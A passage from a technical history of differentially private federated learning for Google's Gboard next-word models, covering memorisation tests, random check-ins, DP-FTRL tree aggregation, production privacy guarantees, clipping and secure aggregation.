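| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1.37 million | 0 of 3 |
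| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3.68 million | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

Neither attack recovered a phrase that was on only one device, even when that device held nothing else. This is consistent with clipping, which applies the same limit to the length of every device's update, even if the device is full of copies. Phrases on 16 devices did leak once each device held 14 copies. User-level privacy does not rule this out, because its protection weakens quickly as the number of users sharing a phrase grows. Under a slightly tighter version of the group-privacy rule, a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁸) for one user becomes (16, 0.53) for 16 users.

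However, one of the nine single-device phrases ranked about 1,600th out of 2 million. If the model had retained nothing about any of the nine, the chance of at least one ranking that high would be below 1%. The model therefore probably retained a trace of this phrase, though far too little to extract it. The finer differences in the table mean little because there were only three phrases per setting and a single training run.

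### Why a passed test is not a proof

A test of this kind rules out only the attacks someone tried. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that better ways of guessing may exist, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who inspects the parameters directly might learn more. An attacker may also want only to learn whether someone's text was in the training data, which is easier than recovering a phrase.

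*The Secret Sharer* shows that a model can pass a memorisation test without any meaningful privacy guarantee. Its small news model, when trained without differential privacy, completely memorised a single canary, with an exposure of 31. DP-SGD with ε = 5.26 reduced the exposure to 1.8. Training with far less noise, at an ε of one billion, still reduced it to 2.8, although an ε that large guarantees nothing.

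Ramaswamy and colleagues stressed that their test had an advantage over a proof because it covered the whole working system, including any software bugs and any assumptions that real phones violate. A proof covers only an algorithm under stated assumptions. Later researchers developed tests that look for the influence of all of a user's data rather than one planted phrase.

### Random check-ins

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested one way to get a proof in future: let the phones supply the randomness that the server cannot. In 2020 Balle, Kairouz and colleagues, in *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins*, had worked out such a protocol. Its basic version has N devices and T rounds:

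1. Each device decides with probability p to take part and picks one of the T rounds at random. It tells nobody else in advance.
2. In each round, the server picks one device at random from those that have checked in and ignores the others.
3. The chosen device computes a gradient, adds enough noise to give its own update a local guarantee of ε₀, and sends it.
4. If no device checked in, the server applies a dummy update that contains only noise.

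An observer who sees every intermediate model doesn't know which round a device picked, or whether it took part at all. If the local noise satisfies the definition with δ = 0, the guarantee for the whole run is

ε = p(e^ε₀ − 1)√(2e^ε₀ ln(1/δ)/T) + p²e^ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)²/(2T).

The server can calculate this without the value of N. With a million devices, 10,000 rounds, p = 1% and δ = 10⁻⁹, a local ε₀ of 1 becomes about 0.002, and an ε₀ of 5 becomes about 1.2. But at ε₀ = 8, the formula gives more than 200, which is worse than the device's local guarantee. The amplification works only if each device adds a lot of noise to its own update.

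Gaussian noise makes this much harder because it always needs a δ above zero, and for that case Balle and colleagues could prove only a weaker bound, with 8ε₀ in place of every ε₀. In the same example, a local ε₀ of 1 with Gaussian noise gives a bound above 200.

The protocol also wastes up to 37% of its rounds on dummy updates when p = T/N, which means that one device checks in per round on average. A second version averages the updates of all devices that check in, which avoids dummy updates but gives a weaker guarantee for the same local noise. A third allows each device to be available for only part of the training. Its analysis assumes that these periods all have the same length and that a new one begins in every round, but real phones are available less regularly.

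A phone also has to take part in the round it chose, but its owner may have unplugged it by then. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) added in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* that phones may have to track how many rounds the server completes while they are available in order to spread their choices evenly.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (2020), one reviewer asked what happens when a chosen device drops out, and Balle and colleagues agreed that the model would suffer. The same reviewer warned that traffic patterns could reveal who took part, which is especially dangerous when a round uses a single device's update. The reviewer also objected that the paper had no experiments. The meta-review recorded concerns that the method was "not fully practical". Balle and colleagues wrote in the paper that their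 assumptions would not hold in every real system.

Other researchers kept the idea of letting devices decide whether to participate and improved the mathematics. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins* (Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi, 2022) gives a tighter bound on privacy loss and a numerical method for calculating the guarantee with Gaussian noise, though its protocol requires a trusted intermediary to shuffle the messages. *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) has each device track its own privacy loss, but protects single training examples rather than whole users. In 2021, four of the five researchers who wrote the original check-in paper had introduced an algorithm whose guarantee does not depend on random participation.

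## 2021 to 2022: noise that needs no random sampling, and the first certified production model

At ICML in 2021, Kairouz and colleagues presented DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which does not need random sampling. Like DP-FedAvg, it clips updates and adds Gaussian noise, but part of each round's noise cancels noise from earlier rounds. This recovers much of the accuracy lost without random sampling. In February 2022, Google announced a Spanish next-word model for Gboard trained with DP-FTRL, the first production model of its kind with a formal privacy guarantee.

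### Protecting the running sum

Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the sums of the clipped updates in each round, and let S_t = U₁ + … + U_t be the running sum. If the server uses a constant learning rate η and no momentum, the model after t rounds is

θ_t = θ₀ + (η/m) · S_t.

The model depends on the updates only through their running sum S_t, so the noise in S_t matters more than the noise in any single U. DP-FedAvg adds fresh noise of standard deviation zζ to every U, so after t rounds the noise in S_t has standard deviation zζ√t.

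DP-FTRL adds noise to the running sums instead, using tree aggregation, a method that other researchers had developed around 2010 for publishing running totals of a data stream. With eight rounds it works as follows:

1. The server sets up a binary tree with eight leaves, one per round. Above them are four nodes that each cover two rounds, two nodes that each cover four, and a root that covers all eight.
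2. The server gives each of the 15 nodes its own noise vector, with standard deviation zζ in every entry.
3. After each round, the server adds that round's U to its leaf and to every node above it.
4. To get a running sum, the server adds up the fewest finished nodes that cover the rounds so far. For round 7 these are the nodes for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7. For round 8 the root is enough.

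The number of nodes in step 4 equals the number of ones in t's binary form. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, so S₇ contains three noise vectors, while 8 is 1000, so S₈ contains one.

For example, noise cancels between rounds 3 and 4. After round 3, the model contains two noise vectors, one from the node for rounds 1–2 and one from the node for round 3. After round 4, it contains only the noise from the node for rounds 1–4. The step between them therefore removes two old noise vectors and adds a new one. This step alone is noisier than a DP-FedAvg step with the same z, but the model ends up closer to where it would have been without noise.

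The tree has a privacy cost, because one contribution now affects several noisy nodes. For a device that joins once in T rounds, the number of affected nodes is at most log₂(T + 1), rounded up, so

ρ = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ / (2z²).

With independent noise, one contribution adds only 1/(2z²) to ρ. For a fair comparison, the tree therefore needs a larger z so that both methods have the same ρ. The table shows the resulting noise in the running sum, in units of ζ/√(2ρ), for devices that join once.

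| Rounds T | Independent noise, last round | Tree, noisiest round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 10.5 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 14.5 |

The tree does not help in a very short run, but its noise grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kairouz and colleagues showed that, for one pass through the data, DP-FTRL adds about as much noise to the final model as DP-SGD with privacy amplification, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for DP-FTRL holds for data in any order, even one that an adversary chooses. The guarantee also holds when each update depends on earlier noisy models, as it does in training.

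For t rounds, the server needs extra memory for at most log₂(t) + 2 vectors the size of the model. For 2,000 rounds that is 13 vectors, which is easily manageable for a keyboard model.

### What a second contribution costs

Keyboard training usually needs each phone to contribute more than once. If a phone contributes c times to the rounds under one node, it can change that node's sum by up to cζ, because all its updates might point in the same direction. The squared sensitivity of the whole tree, in units of ζ², is therefore the sum of c² over all nodes. The next table shows this calculation for two users in the eight-round tree.

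| Nodes covering | User who joins rounds 1 and 5 | User who joins rounds 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| Two rounds | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2² = 4 |
| Four rounds | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2² = 4 |
| Eight rounds | 2² = 4 | 2² = 4 |
| Squared sensitivity | 10 | 14 |

Dividing the squared sensitivity by 2z² gives ρ. With z = 7, ρ is 0.102 for the first user's contributions and 0.143 for the second user's. A single contribution has a squared sensitivity of 4, so two contributions would have a combined squared sensitivity of 8 if they shared no nodes.

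Minimum separation matters because two contributions that are b rounds apart can't both fall under a node that covers b rounds or fewer. On this tree, the worst case is 14 with no separation rule, 12 with a minimum separation of two, and 10 with a minimum separation of four, which leaves only the root to share. Some neighbouring rounds, such as 4 and 5, also share only the root and give 10, but the guarantee has to cover the worst pattern that the rules allow.

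The maximum number of times a user participates matters even more with tree noise than with independent noise, where the squared sensitivity equals the number of contributions. On the tree, a user's k contributions under one node add k² to the squared sensitivity. A user who joins all eight rounds has a squared sensitivity of 8 with independent noise and 120 on the tree.

The accounting software takes the number of rounds, the minimum separation and the maximum participations, and searches for the allowed participation pattern that gives the weakest privacy guarantee. It doesn't need the population size or the probability that a phone joins a round. The limits on separation and participations are easy to enforce on real phones, unlike random selection. As McMahan and Thakurta explain, each device can record which models it has contributed to and skip later rounds, so the server doesn't need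 to identify the device.

### The accounting error of 2021

The conference version of the DP-FTRL paper got this calculation wrong. When one tree covered several passes through the data, the accounting did not allow for one user contributing to the same node more than once, so the reported ε was too low. On the eight-round tree, counting 4 for each contribution gives 8 for two contributions instead of 10 to 14, and 32 for eight contributions instead of 120. Yin-Tat Lee found the error independently of the team, and Thomas Steinke supplied a correct accounting method with a proof.

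The corrected paper describes three ways to train for several passes. The server can keep a single tree and account for the extra privacy loss from shared nodes, start a new tree after every pass, or start a new one every few passes. Contributions to different trees share no nodes, so their privacy losses add. But the final noise from the old tree stays in the model permanently, and each restart adds more.

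Kairouz and colleagues give an example of training for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, at ε ≈ 23. A single tree needs a noise multiplier of 32. Restarting the tree reduces this to 7 with a restart after every pass, 8.5 with one every 5 passes, and 12 with one every 20 passes. In their experiments, neither a single tree nor a restart after every pass came close to the accuracy of DP-SGD with amplification. Less frequent restarts did much better, and beat amplified DP-SGD when ε was large enough. The crossover came at a larger ε than in shorter training, but stayed below 15.

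The correction did not affect the algorithm, the proof for a single pass, or the accounting for trees that restart after every pass. The main next-word experiments were also unaffected, because no user contributed to the same tree twice.

### The StackOverflow benchmark

These experiments used public posts from Stack Overflow. The posts are grouped by author, so researchers can treat each author as a simulated device. The dataset has 342,477 training users with about 136 million examples, a validation set of 10,000 examples, and a test set of about 16.6 million. Later work on correlated noise used the same benchmark.

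The model is a single-layer LSTM with 670 units and about 4 million parameters. Its vocabulary of roughly 10,000 words accounts for almost half of the parameters. Accuracy is the share of words that the model's top guess gets right, excluding end-of-sentence markers and words outside the vocabulary. The 2017 Reddit experiment counted words outside the vocabulary as errors, so its accuracies are not comparable with these.

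Kairouz and colleagues trained for 1,600 rounds with 100 users per round. Each selected user made one pass over at most 256 of their examples, in batches of 16. The server drew a new random sample of users each round for DP-FedAvg. For DP-FTRL, it shuffled the users once and took the next 100 each round, so the run used 160,000 users, each once. Both methods used server momentum of 0.9. The team set δ to 10⁻⁶, which is about 0.34 when multiplied by the number of users and much looser than the 10⁻¹⁰ in Gboard.

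Without noise, the model reached 24.89% accuracy with DP-FedAvg and 25.15% with DP-FTRL. The table shows the test results with noise.

| DP-FedAvg with amplification: ε | Noise multiplier z | Accuracy | DP-FTRL: ε | Noise multiplier z | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18.20 | 0.3 | 18.89% | 18.71 | 1.13 | 21.33% |
| 7.51 | 0.4 | 18.30% | 7.83 | 2.33 | 20.22% |
| 3.93 | 0.5 | 17.94% | 4.19 | 4.03 | 18.49% |
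| 2.40 | 0.6 | 17.48% | 2.60 | 6.21 | 17.60% |
| 1.61 | 0.7 | 17.13% | 1.77 | 8.83 | 16.52% |

DP-FTRL was clearly better than DP-FedAvg at moderate and large ε, about equal near ε = 2.5, and worse below that. Its ε is slightly higher in every row, but the difference is far too small to explain a gap of two percentage points. DP-FedAvg has the advantage at small ε because amplification is most effective when each round is already noisy.

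In the second row, DP-FTRL has almost six times the noise multiplier of DP-FedAvg but gives the more accurate model because its running sums contain less noise. After 1,600 rounds, DP-FedAvg's independent noise with z = 0.4 adds up to a standard deviation of 0.4 × √1,600 = 16 times the clip norm. In binary, 1,600 has three ones, so the noise from DP-FTRL's tree has a standard deviation of only 2.33 × √3, or about 4 times the clip norm.

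The comparison favors DP-FedAvg, because its ε assumes random sampling that phones can't provide. Without amplification, z = 0.4 gives an ε of about 16 for someone who joins just once. Kairouz and colleagues also plotted DP-FedAvg without amplification, which was less accurate than the amplified version at every ε and needed 400 users per round to come close. DP-FTRL with 400 users per round beat amplified DP-FedAvg with 100 users per round at every ε they tested.

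Two refinements contributed a lot to DP-FTRL's results, the first of which was momentum. Momentum smooths jumps in the amount of noise in the running sum between rounds. For example, the sum contains three noise vectors in round 7 but only one in round 8. At ε = 7.83, momentum raised accuracy from 15.46% to 18.86%. DP-FedAvg gained almost nothing from momentum at a similar ε, although both methods gained about four points from it without noise.

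The second was James Honaker's 2015 method for reading the tree more efficiently. The sum for rounds 1–4 can be read from its own node, from the two nodes below it, or from the four leaves. These estimates contain independent noise, so a weighted average of them is more precise. For large nodes, this nearly halves the variance. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the server only combines numbers that already contain noise. At the same ε of 7.83, accuracy rose again, from 18.86% to 20.22%.

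An accuracy of 20.22% is still almost five points below the result without noise. As in 2017, the remedy was to use more devices. Kairouz and colleagues first looked for the largest noise multiplier that still gave 24.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. It was 0.007 for DP-FedAvg and 0.149 for DP-FTRL. This was too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, with ε at 364 for DP-FTRL and about 18 million for DP-FedAvg.

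They then assumed, as McMahan and colleagues had with the Reddit model, that accuracy stays the same if the noise multiplier and the cohort size grow together. In a test that supported this, multiplying both by ten changed DP-FTRL's accuracy from 24.51% to 24.67%. On this assumption, DP-FTRL reaches ε = 9.76 with 5,060 users per round and ε = 4.11 with 16,300. DP-FedAvg would need all 342,000 users in every round to reach ε = 9.42.

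These last figures come from the accounting, not from training runs of that size, and they depend on the population size. With a million users, DP-FedAvg gains much more from amplification and reaches ε = 8.11 with 9,560 users per round. DP-FTRL still does better, reaching ε = 7.57 with 3,850 users per round.

### The Spanish model of February 2022

Google's production team chose DP-FTRL over random check-ins. According to McMahan and Thakurta, random check-ins would have required complex changes to the team's infrastructure, and random participation gives no protection when few phones are available. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are connected, the server must take all of them or wait.

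The new model had about 1.3 million parameters, like the Spanish model of 2020. It trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round and a noise multiplier of 7. Xu and colleagues write that simulations on the StackOverflow benchmark guided how they set the number of devices and the noise multiplier. The noise in the average update was about 0.0011 times the clip norm (7/6,500), slightly below the 0.0015 at which the simulated model still reached 24.5% accuracy.

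A timer on each phone let it contribute at most once every 24 hours. The privacy calculation measures the separation between a phone's contributions in training rounds, so the separation depended on how fast training ran. Training averaged about 333 rounds a day, and the smallest separation the team observed was 313 rounds.

These figures are enough to reproduce the published guarantee. Six days with one contribution a day allow six contributions. If they are at least 313 rounds apart, the costliest pattern is rounds 1, 314, 627, 940, 1,253 and 1,566. Because 2,000 is not a power of two, the server's tree is really a row of smaller complete trees, the first three covering 1,024, 512 and 256 rounds. The squared sensitivity is then the sum of three parts:

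- The first four contributions fall in the tree of 1,024 rounds. Nodes that cover 256 rounds or fewer hold at most one contribution each, and the nine levels of these nodes add 9 × 4 = 36. The two nodes that cover 512 rounds hold two contributions each and add 8. The top node holds all four and adds 16. The total is 60.
- The fifth contribution is alone in the tree of 512 rounds, where it affects 10 nodes and adds 10.
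- The sixth is alone in the tree of 256 rounds and adds 9.

The squared sensitivity is 79, so ρ = 79/(2 × 7²) ≈ 0.81, the figure McMahan and Thakurta announced. Xu and Zhang convert it to ε = 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Much of the privacy protection came from the separation between a phone's contributions. If the same six contributions could fall in consecutive rounds, the squared sensitivity would be 326, giving ρ ≈ 3.3 and an ε of about 21. The published figure is for the worst case, and many users had better protection. A phone that joined only once, for example, had a ρ of at most 0.11.

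Independent noise would need a multiplier of only 1.9 to give the same ρ for six contributions. But after 2,000 rounds, the noise in the running sum would be about 86 times the clip norm, compared with 17 times for the tree.

The 2020 model also trained for 2,000 rounds, but with 20,000 devices per round and a noise multiplier of 0.8. Relative to the clip norm, each round's average contained about 27 times as much noise in 2022 as in 2020, but the final sum contained only about 1.5 times as much, again ignoring momentum. McMahan and Thakurta report in their announcement that the new model's quality was better than the earlier one's, but they don't say by how much. They also don't compare it with a model trained without noise, so it is unknown how much accuracy this guarantee sacrificed in production.

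### The conditions attached to the claim

The guarantee is device-level and uses the zero-out definition, like those in Google's other keyboard papers. It covers every intermediate model as well as the final one, which matters because the server sends each intermediate model to thousands of phones.

It also depends on phones keeping to the participation limit. Xu and colleagues, who used the same definition for later Gboard models, state that their guarantees hold for "well-behaved clients", meaning devices that follow the algorithm. A phone that ignores the timer weakens only its own protection. They also do not count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning, in which developers train several models on private data and keep the best settings.

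Users also had to trust Google's server. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a training service that combines updates immediately, without logging individual updates or giving anyone access to them. A team separate from Gboard runs the service, and Google enforces these restrictions through internal access rules and code reviews.

McMahan and Thakurta compared their ρ of 0.81 with the 2.63 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census, though the two releases are so different that the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. They called the Spanish model a proof of concept, recommended attack-based tests as an additional safeguard, and wrote that Google was "still far" from showing that the approach was possible for most machine-learning models or products.

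## 2023 to 2025: certified guarantees for every Gboard language model

In 2022 Google certified one production model, for Spanish. Over the following year the Gboard team made the method routine and used it to launch more than twenty models. Xu and colleagues described this work in 2023. Their results also show that a language with few phones can't get as strong a guarantee as a language with many, whatever algorithm is used.

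### The routine

For each new model, the team works through the following steps:

1. Pretrain the model on public web text.
2. In simulations with public data and small cohorts, find the largest amount of noise that still gives an accurate model.
3. Raise the cohort size m and the noise multiplier z by the same factor, until the guarantee is strong enough or the system can't supply more phones.
4. Estimate how many devices there are, and set a timer that keeps each phone out of training for a fixed period after it contributes.
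5. Train the model, then work out the smallest separation and the maximum participations from the times at which rounds finished, and calculate ρ from them.

If even the largest possible cohort doesn't meet the target, the team adds more noise and accepts a less accurate model. All the models in the 2023 results used m = 6,500 and z = 7, like the earlier Spanish model.

Because the timer counts hours, not rounds, nobody knows the exact ρ until training ends. As McMahan and colleagues explained in 2024, a system could instead make phones wait a set number of rounds, but developers would have to choose that number in advance. If they set it too high, training could halt for lack of eligible phones, and if they set it too low, the protection would be weaker than it could have been.

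The team sets timers in whole days because phones follow a daily cycle. The number of rounds that fit into 36 hours, for example, depends on whether those hours include one night or two, and the team has to base the guarantee on the smallest number.

Longer timers bring diminishing returns. In Spain, a 24-hour timer gave a separation of 313 rounds in 2022, and a timer six times as long later gave 526, less than double. Each phone could contribute at most three times in the later run, which implies that the run lasted between 12 and 18 days and completed roughly 105 to 160 rounds a day, compared with 333 a day in 2022. The slowdown is probably due in part to the longer timer, which leaves fewer phones eligible at any moment.

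### Raising noise and cohort size together

Step 3 depends on the same hypothesis as the 2017 and 2021 large-cohort estimates, that accuracy stays the same if z and m grow in proportion. Those estimates were based on simulations.

Xu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real phones by training with either 500 phones per round and z = 0.54 or 6,500 phones per round and z = 7. The noise in the average is about 0.0011 times the clip norm in both cases. On more than three language tasks, models trained with the larger cohort learned faster at the start and reached similar or slightly better final accuracy.

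The two settings give very different guarantees. For the Spanish population of about 4.21 million devices and 1,900 rounds of tree aggregation, using 500 phones per round would give a ρ of about 19 and an ε of about 60, even though each phone would need to contribute only once. With 6,500 phones per round, ρ was 0.35, although a phone could contribute up to three times. The larger rounds require 13 times as much computation on people's phones.

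McMahan and colleagues later repeated the test with a newer noise scheme. In Brazil, they raised the cohort from 6,500 phones to 12,000 and the noise multiplier from 8.7 to 16.1. After 2,000 rounds, accuracy was 13.86% with the smaller cohort and 13.96% with the larger, a difference well within the variation between neighbouring rounds. In a similar test in Portugal, accuracy was 13.76% with 3,000 phones and 13.66% with 6,000. Brazil is the better comparison because in Portugal the noise less than doubled when the cohort doubled, and the second run was shorter.

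The Brazilian test also shows why this method gains less than it seems to. Since ρ is proportional to 1/z², the change in z alone should have cut ρ to less than a third of its earlier value. But ρ fell only from 0.022 to 0.014, because the separation dropped from 2,001 rounds to 1,181 and a phone could now contribute twice.

### The population limit

If each round uses m devices and each device has to wait b rounds between contributions, any b consecutive rounds need b × m different devices. With N devices in total, b therefore can't exceed N/m. For m = 6,500, the maximum separation is about 647 rounds for Spain's 4.21 million devices and about 127 for Portugal's 0.83 million.

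The next table compares this ceiling with what happened in several of the 2023 next-word models. The populations are estimates.

| Model | Devices (millions) | Ceiling on separation | Actual separation | Maximum participations | Rounds | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 127 | 54 | 8 | 530 | 1.86 |
| English, Britain | 2.38 | 366 | 226 | 4 | 980 | 0.48 |
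| French, France | 2.79 | 429 | 180 | 5 | 1,280 | 0.89 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 498 | 212 | 4 | 930 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 647 | 526 | 3 | 1,900 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,187 | 170 | 6 | 1,290 | 1.14 |
| English, United States | 13 | 2,000 | 371 | 7 | 2,800 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 2,553 | 909 | 3 | 3,600 | 0.45 |

Portugal's ρ is more than five times Spain's, although its model trained for less than a third as many rounds, because a phone in Portugal can contribute more times within a single tree. In Spain, two of a phone's contributions can fall in the first tree of 1,024 rounds, where they add 24 to the squared sensitivity, and the third falls in the next tree and adds 10. The total of 34 gives ρ = 34/98 ≈ 0.35. In Portugal, all eight contributions can fall under one node that covers 512 rounds. That node alone adds 8² = 64, and the total is about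 182. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantees are ε = 5.37 for Spain and ε = 13.69 for Portugal.

Better scheduling would have improved Portugal's privacy guarantee, but not enough to close the gap. If its phones had waited the maximum of 127 rounds between contributions, each could have contributed at most five times in 530 rounds, and the same calculation gives ρ ≈ 0.84.

A large population doesn't guarantee a small ρ either. The American model, with a 48-hour timer and a long training run, ended with a separation of 371 rounds out of a possible 2,000. A later American run with a 144-hour timer and 1,360 rounds reduced ρ from 1.31 to 0.25. Xu and colleagues report that only a few models came close to their ceilings.

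The ceiling assumes that all phones take turns, but in practice they don't. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, looked back at a Japanese model that trained with a timer for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. In that time, 35.5 million devices were available at least once. The run needed 19.5 million contributions, so no phone had to contribute twice. Yet only 8.5 million devices contributed, an average of 2.3 times each. The server never sent a task to another 20.5 million, and the remaining 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished any. Phones that were available often, or at hours when few others were, were the most likely to take part.

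### Results with real users

In live experiments, the team compared each new model with the one already in use. The team measured the share of suggestions that users tapped and the share of predictions that matched the word the user finally entered.

| Model | Previous model | Change in suggestions tapped | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, Germany | N-gram | +8.28% | +12.49% |
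| Portuguese, Portugal | N-gram | +3.99% | +7.82% |
| French, France | N-gram | +3.78% | +8.50% |
| English, Britain | N-gram | +3.26% | +7.72% |
| Spanish, Spain | Private network of 2022 | +0.29% | +0.48% |
| English, India | Network without privacy | +0.19% | +0.40% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | Network without privacy | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| Spanish, Mexico | Network without privacy | −0.15% | +0.29% |
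| English, United States | Network without privacy | −0.39% | +0.11% |

The large gains came from replacing n-gram models with neural networks. The rows with a non-private network as the baseline better show how privacy affects performance. In those rows, users in the United States and Mexico tapped slightly fewer suggestions, but accuracy rose slightly everywhere.

These comparisons still don't isolate the effect of clipping and noise, because the private models were also pretrained on public data. Zhang and colleagues credit pretraining and careful tuning for the nearly neutral result in the United States. The comparisons show that Google replaced its non-private networks with almost no loss in performance for users, but the same improvements without noise might have produced even better models.

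The team also launched seven models that re-rank candidate words as someone types. With these models, users modified 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% more words per minute. The models' ε ranged from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for Portuguese in Portugal.

The Spanish model was already good enough at next-word prediction after 1,240 rounds, but the team trained it for 1,900 because inline phrase completion, which uses the same model, kept improving. The keyboard offered completions for 4.2% more words with the round 1,240 model than with the 2022 model, and 9.5% more with the round 1,900 model.

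### Choosing the clip norm automatically

Developers must choose the clip norm ζ before training, and the best value can vary widely between tasks. In 2021, Galen Andrew and other Google researchers published adaptive clipping, which estimates a suitable value during training. Each phone sends one extra bit, which is 1 if the length of its update is at most the server's current estimate and 0 otherwise. The server adds noise to the number of ones and adjusts the estimate so that about half the updates are shorter than it.

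In the Gboard version, if a fraction f of the phones send a 1, the server multiplies the estimate by e^(−0.2(f − 0.5)), apart from the noise. For example, if 70% of updates are shorter than the estimate, the estimate shrinks by about 4%.

The extra bit costs very little privacy. To keep the same overall guarantee, the server has to raise the noise multiplier for the updates from z to

(z⁻² − (2σ_b)⁻²)^(−1/2),

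where σ_b is the standard deviation of the noise in the count. The team set σ_b to m/20, or 325 for a cohort of 6,500. With z = 7 the new multiplier is 7.0004.

The larger problem is that tree aggregation needs a fixed clip norm, ζ. One node's noise protects the sum of many rounds, and the server scales that noise to one value of ζ. If ζ rose halfway through, a phone could change the sum by more than the noise was meant to cover. The server therefore updates its estimate of ζ every round but applies the new value only when it restarts the tree, at round 128 and then every 1,024 rounds. Each restart adds lasting noise and complicates the privacy accounting.

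In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a fixed clip norm gave models as good as or slightly better than adaptive clipping did, and it was more reliable with large cohorts. With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They don't explain why, but a likely cause is that noise grows with the clip norm ζ, so too large a norm can add enough noise to overwhelm the updates. After round 128, the server can't correct the norm until round 1,152. They avoided such a failure with the British model by starting from a small clip norm.

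The team instead uses adaptive clipping before the final run, with cohorts of 500, to estimate the clip norm ζ. It then fixes ζ at that value for the final run, which uses cohorts of 6,500. For the British model, the estimate settled near 5. The best clip norms and learning rates were so similar across languages that tuning seemed unnecessary.

### Hiding individual updates from the server

Two of the 2023 models, for American English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. In outline, each phone adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel when the server adds everything up. The protocol works with whole numbers that wrap around at some limit M, as hours do on a clock, whereas a model update consists of fractions. Each phone therefore converts its update as follows:

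1. It clips the update to length ζ and multiplies it by a large number s.
2. It applies a random rotation, which keeps the length the same but spreads it evenly, so that no single entry is very large.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, in such a way that the average is right. If the rounded update is too long, it tries again.
4. It shifts the entries so that none is negative, and sends them through the protocol.

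Rounding can make an update longer than ζ, so the noise has to cover a larger sensitivity. With the settings that the team used in production, the new limit ζ′ satisfies

ζ′² = ζ² + d/(4s²) + ζ/s + √d/(2s²).

The second term dominates because rounding adds a small error to each of the model's d parameters. For a model with 2.4 million parameters and ζ = 5, a scale of s = 100 would give ζ′ ≈ 9.2, making ρ 3.4 times as large for the same noise. With s = 1,000, ζ′ would be about 5.06 and ρ would rise by 2.4%.

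Finer rounding needs larger numbers, which take longer to send. M must be large enough that the sum of 6,500 updates doesn't wrap around. In this example, each parameter needs 17 bits with s = 100 and 21 bits with s = 1,000, so the update grows from 5.1 to 6.3 megabytes. Wrapping was still possible in the production system, but Xu and colleagues put its probability below 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

They also report that training was notably slower with secure aggregation. This can weaken the guarantee, because fewer rounds fit into the same timer period. With a 144-hour timer, the Spanish model had a separation of 526 rounds and a ρ of 0.35 without secure aggregation, compared with 349 rounds and a ρ of 0.52 with it. The American model with secure aggregation had a much better ρ than its predecessor, 0.25 instead of 1.31, but this was because of the longer timer and shorter training.

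Secure aggregation alone adds no noise, so users still had to trust the server to add it to the sum. In 2021, Peter Kairouz, Ziyu Liu and Thomas Steinke proposed the distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism, which removes this need by having each phone add its share of the noise, in whole numbers, before secure aggregation.

This is difficult to combine with DP-FTRL because the noise in one round has to cancel noise from earlier rounds, when other phones were taking part. In 2024 Xu and Zhang still listed the combination as work in progress. Zhang and colleagues describe the American model as using DP-FTRL with "SecAgg/DDP" (DDP is distributed differential privacy). But the published guarantee of ρ = 0.25 is for central differential privacy, and Xu and colleagues say they did not consider noise added on the phones.

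### From a policy to every model

In 2023 Google made differential privacy a condition for launching any new Gboard language model trained on user data. By then all of the keyboard's neural next-word models had a differential privacy guarantee. Zhang and colleagues wrote in June that the team was on track to retrain all older federated language models with differential privacy before the end of the year.

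By February 2024, according to Xu and Zhang, Gboard had more than 30 certified models in at least seven languages and 15 countries. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the policy required a guarantee, but not necessarily a strong one. The model for the small Portuguese population described above had the highest ε.

Two models had the lowest value, one for Brazil and one for Spanish speakers in several Latin American countries. Training the Brazilian model with such a strong guarantee took more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and no phone could contribute more than twice. At that cohort size, 16.6 million devices allow a separation of at most about 1,380 rounds, fewer than the 2,000 in the run, so some phones had to contribute a second time. The run also used a correlated noise method that improves on tree aggregation. In Spain, that change alone lowered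 ε from 5.37 to 3.42 with the same number of phones per round.

Replacing the older models took longer than planned. According to McMahan and colleagues, models with differential privacy had replaced all the existing federated ones by May 2025. Xu and Zhang confirmed in *Synthetic and federated* (July 2025) that every Gboard production language model trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. The system still relied on central differential privacy and a trusted server.

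### Apple and Meta

Meta trained a recurrent next-word model on an even larger population, nearly 100 million Android phones, using the system described in *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Each phone works independently and sends its update when it finishes, and secure hardware on the server helps hide individual updates. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for future work, so the model has no privacy budget.

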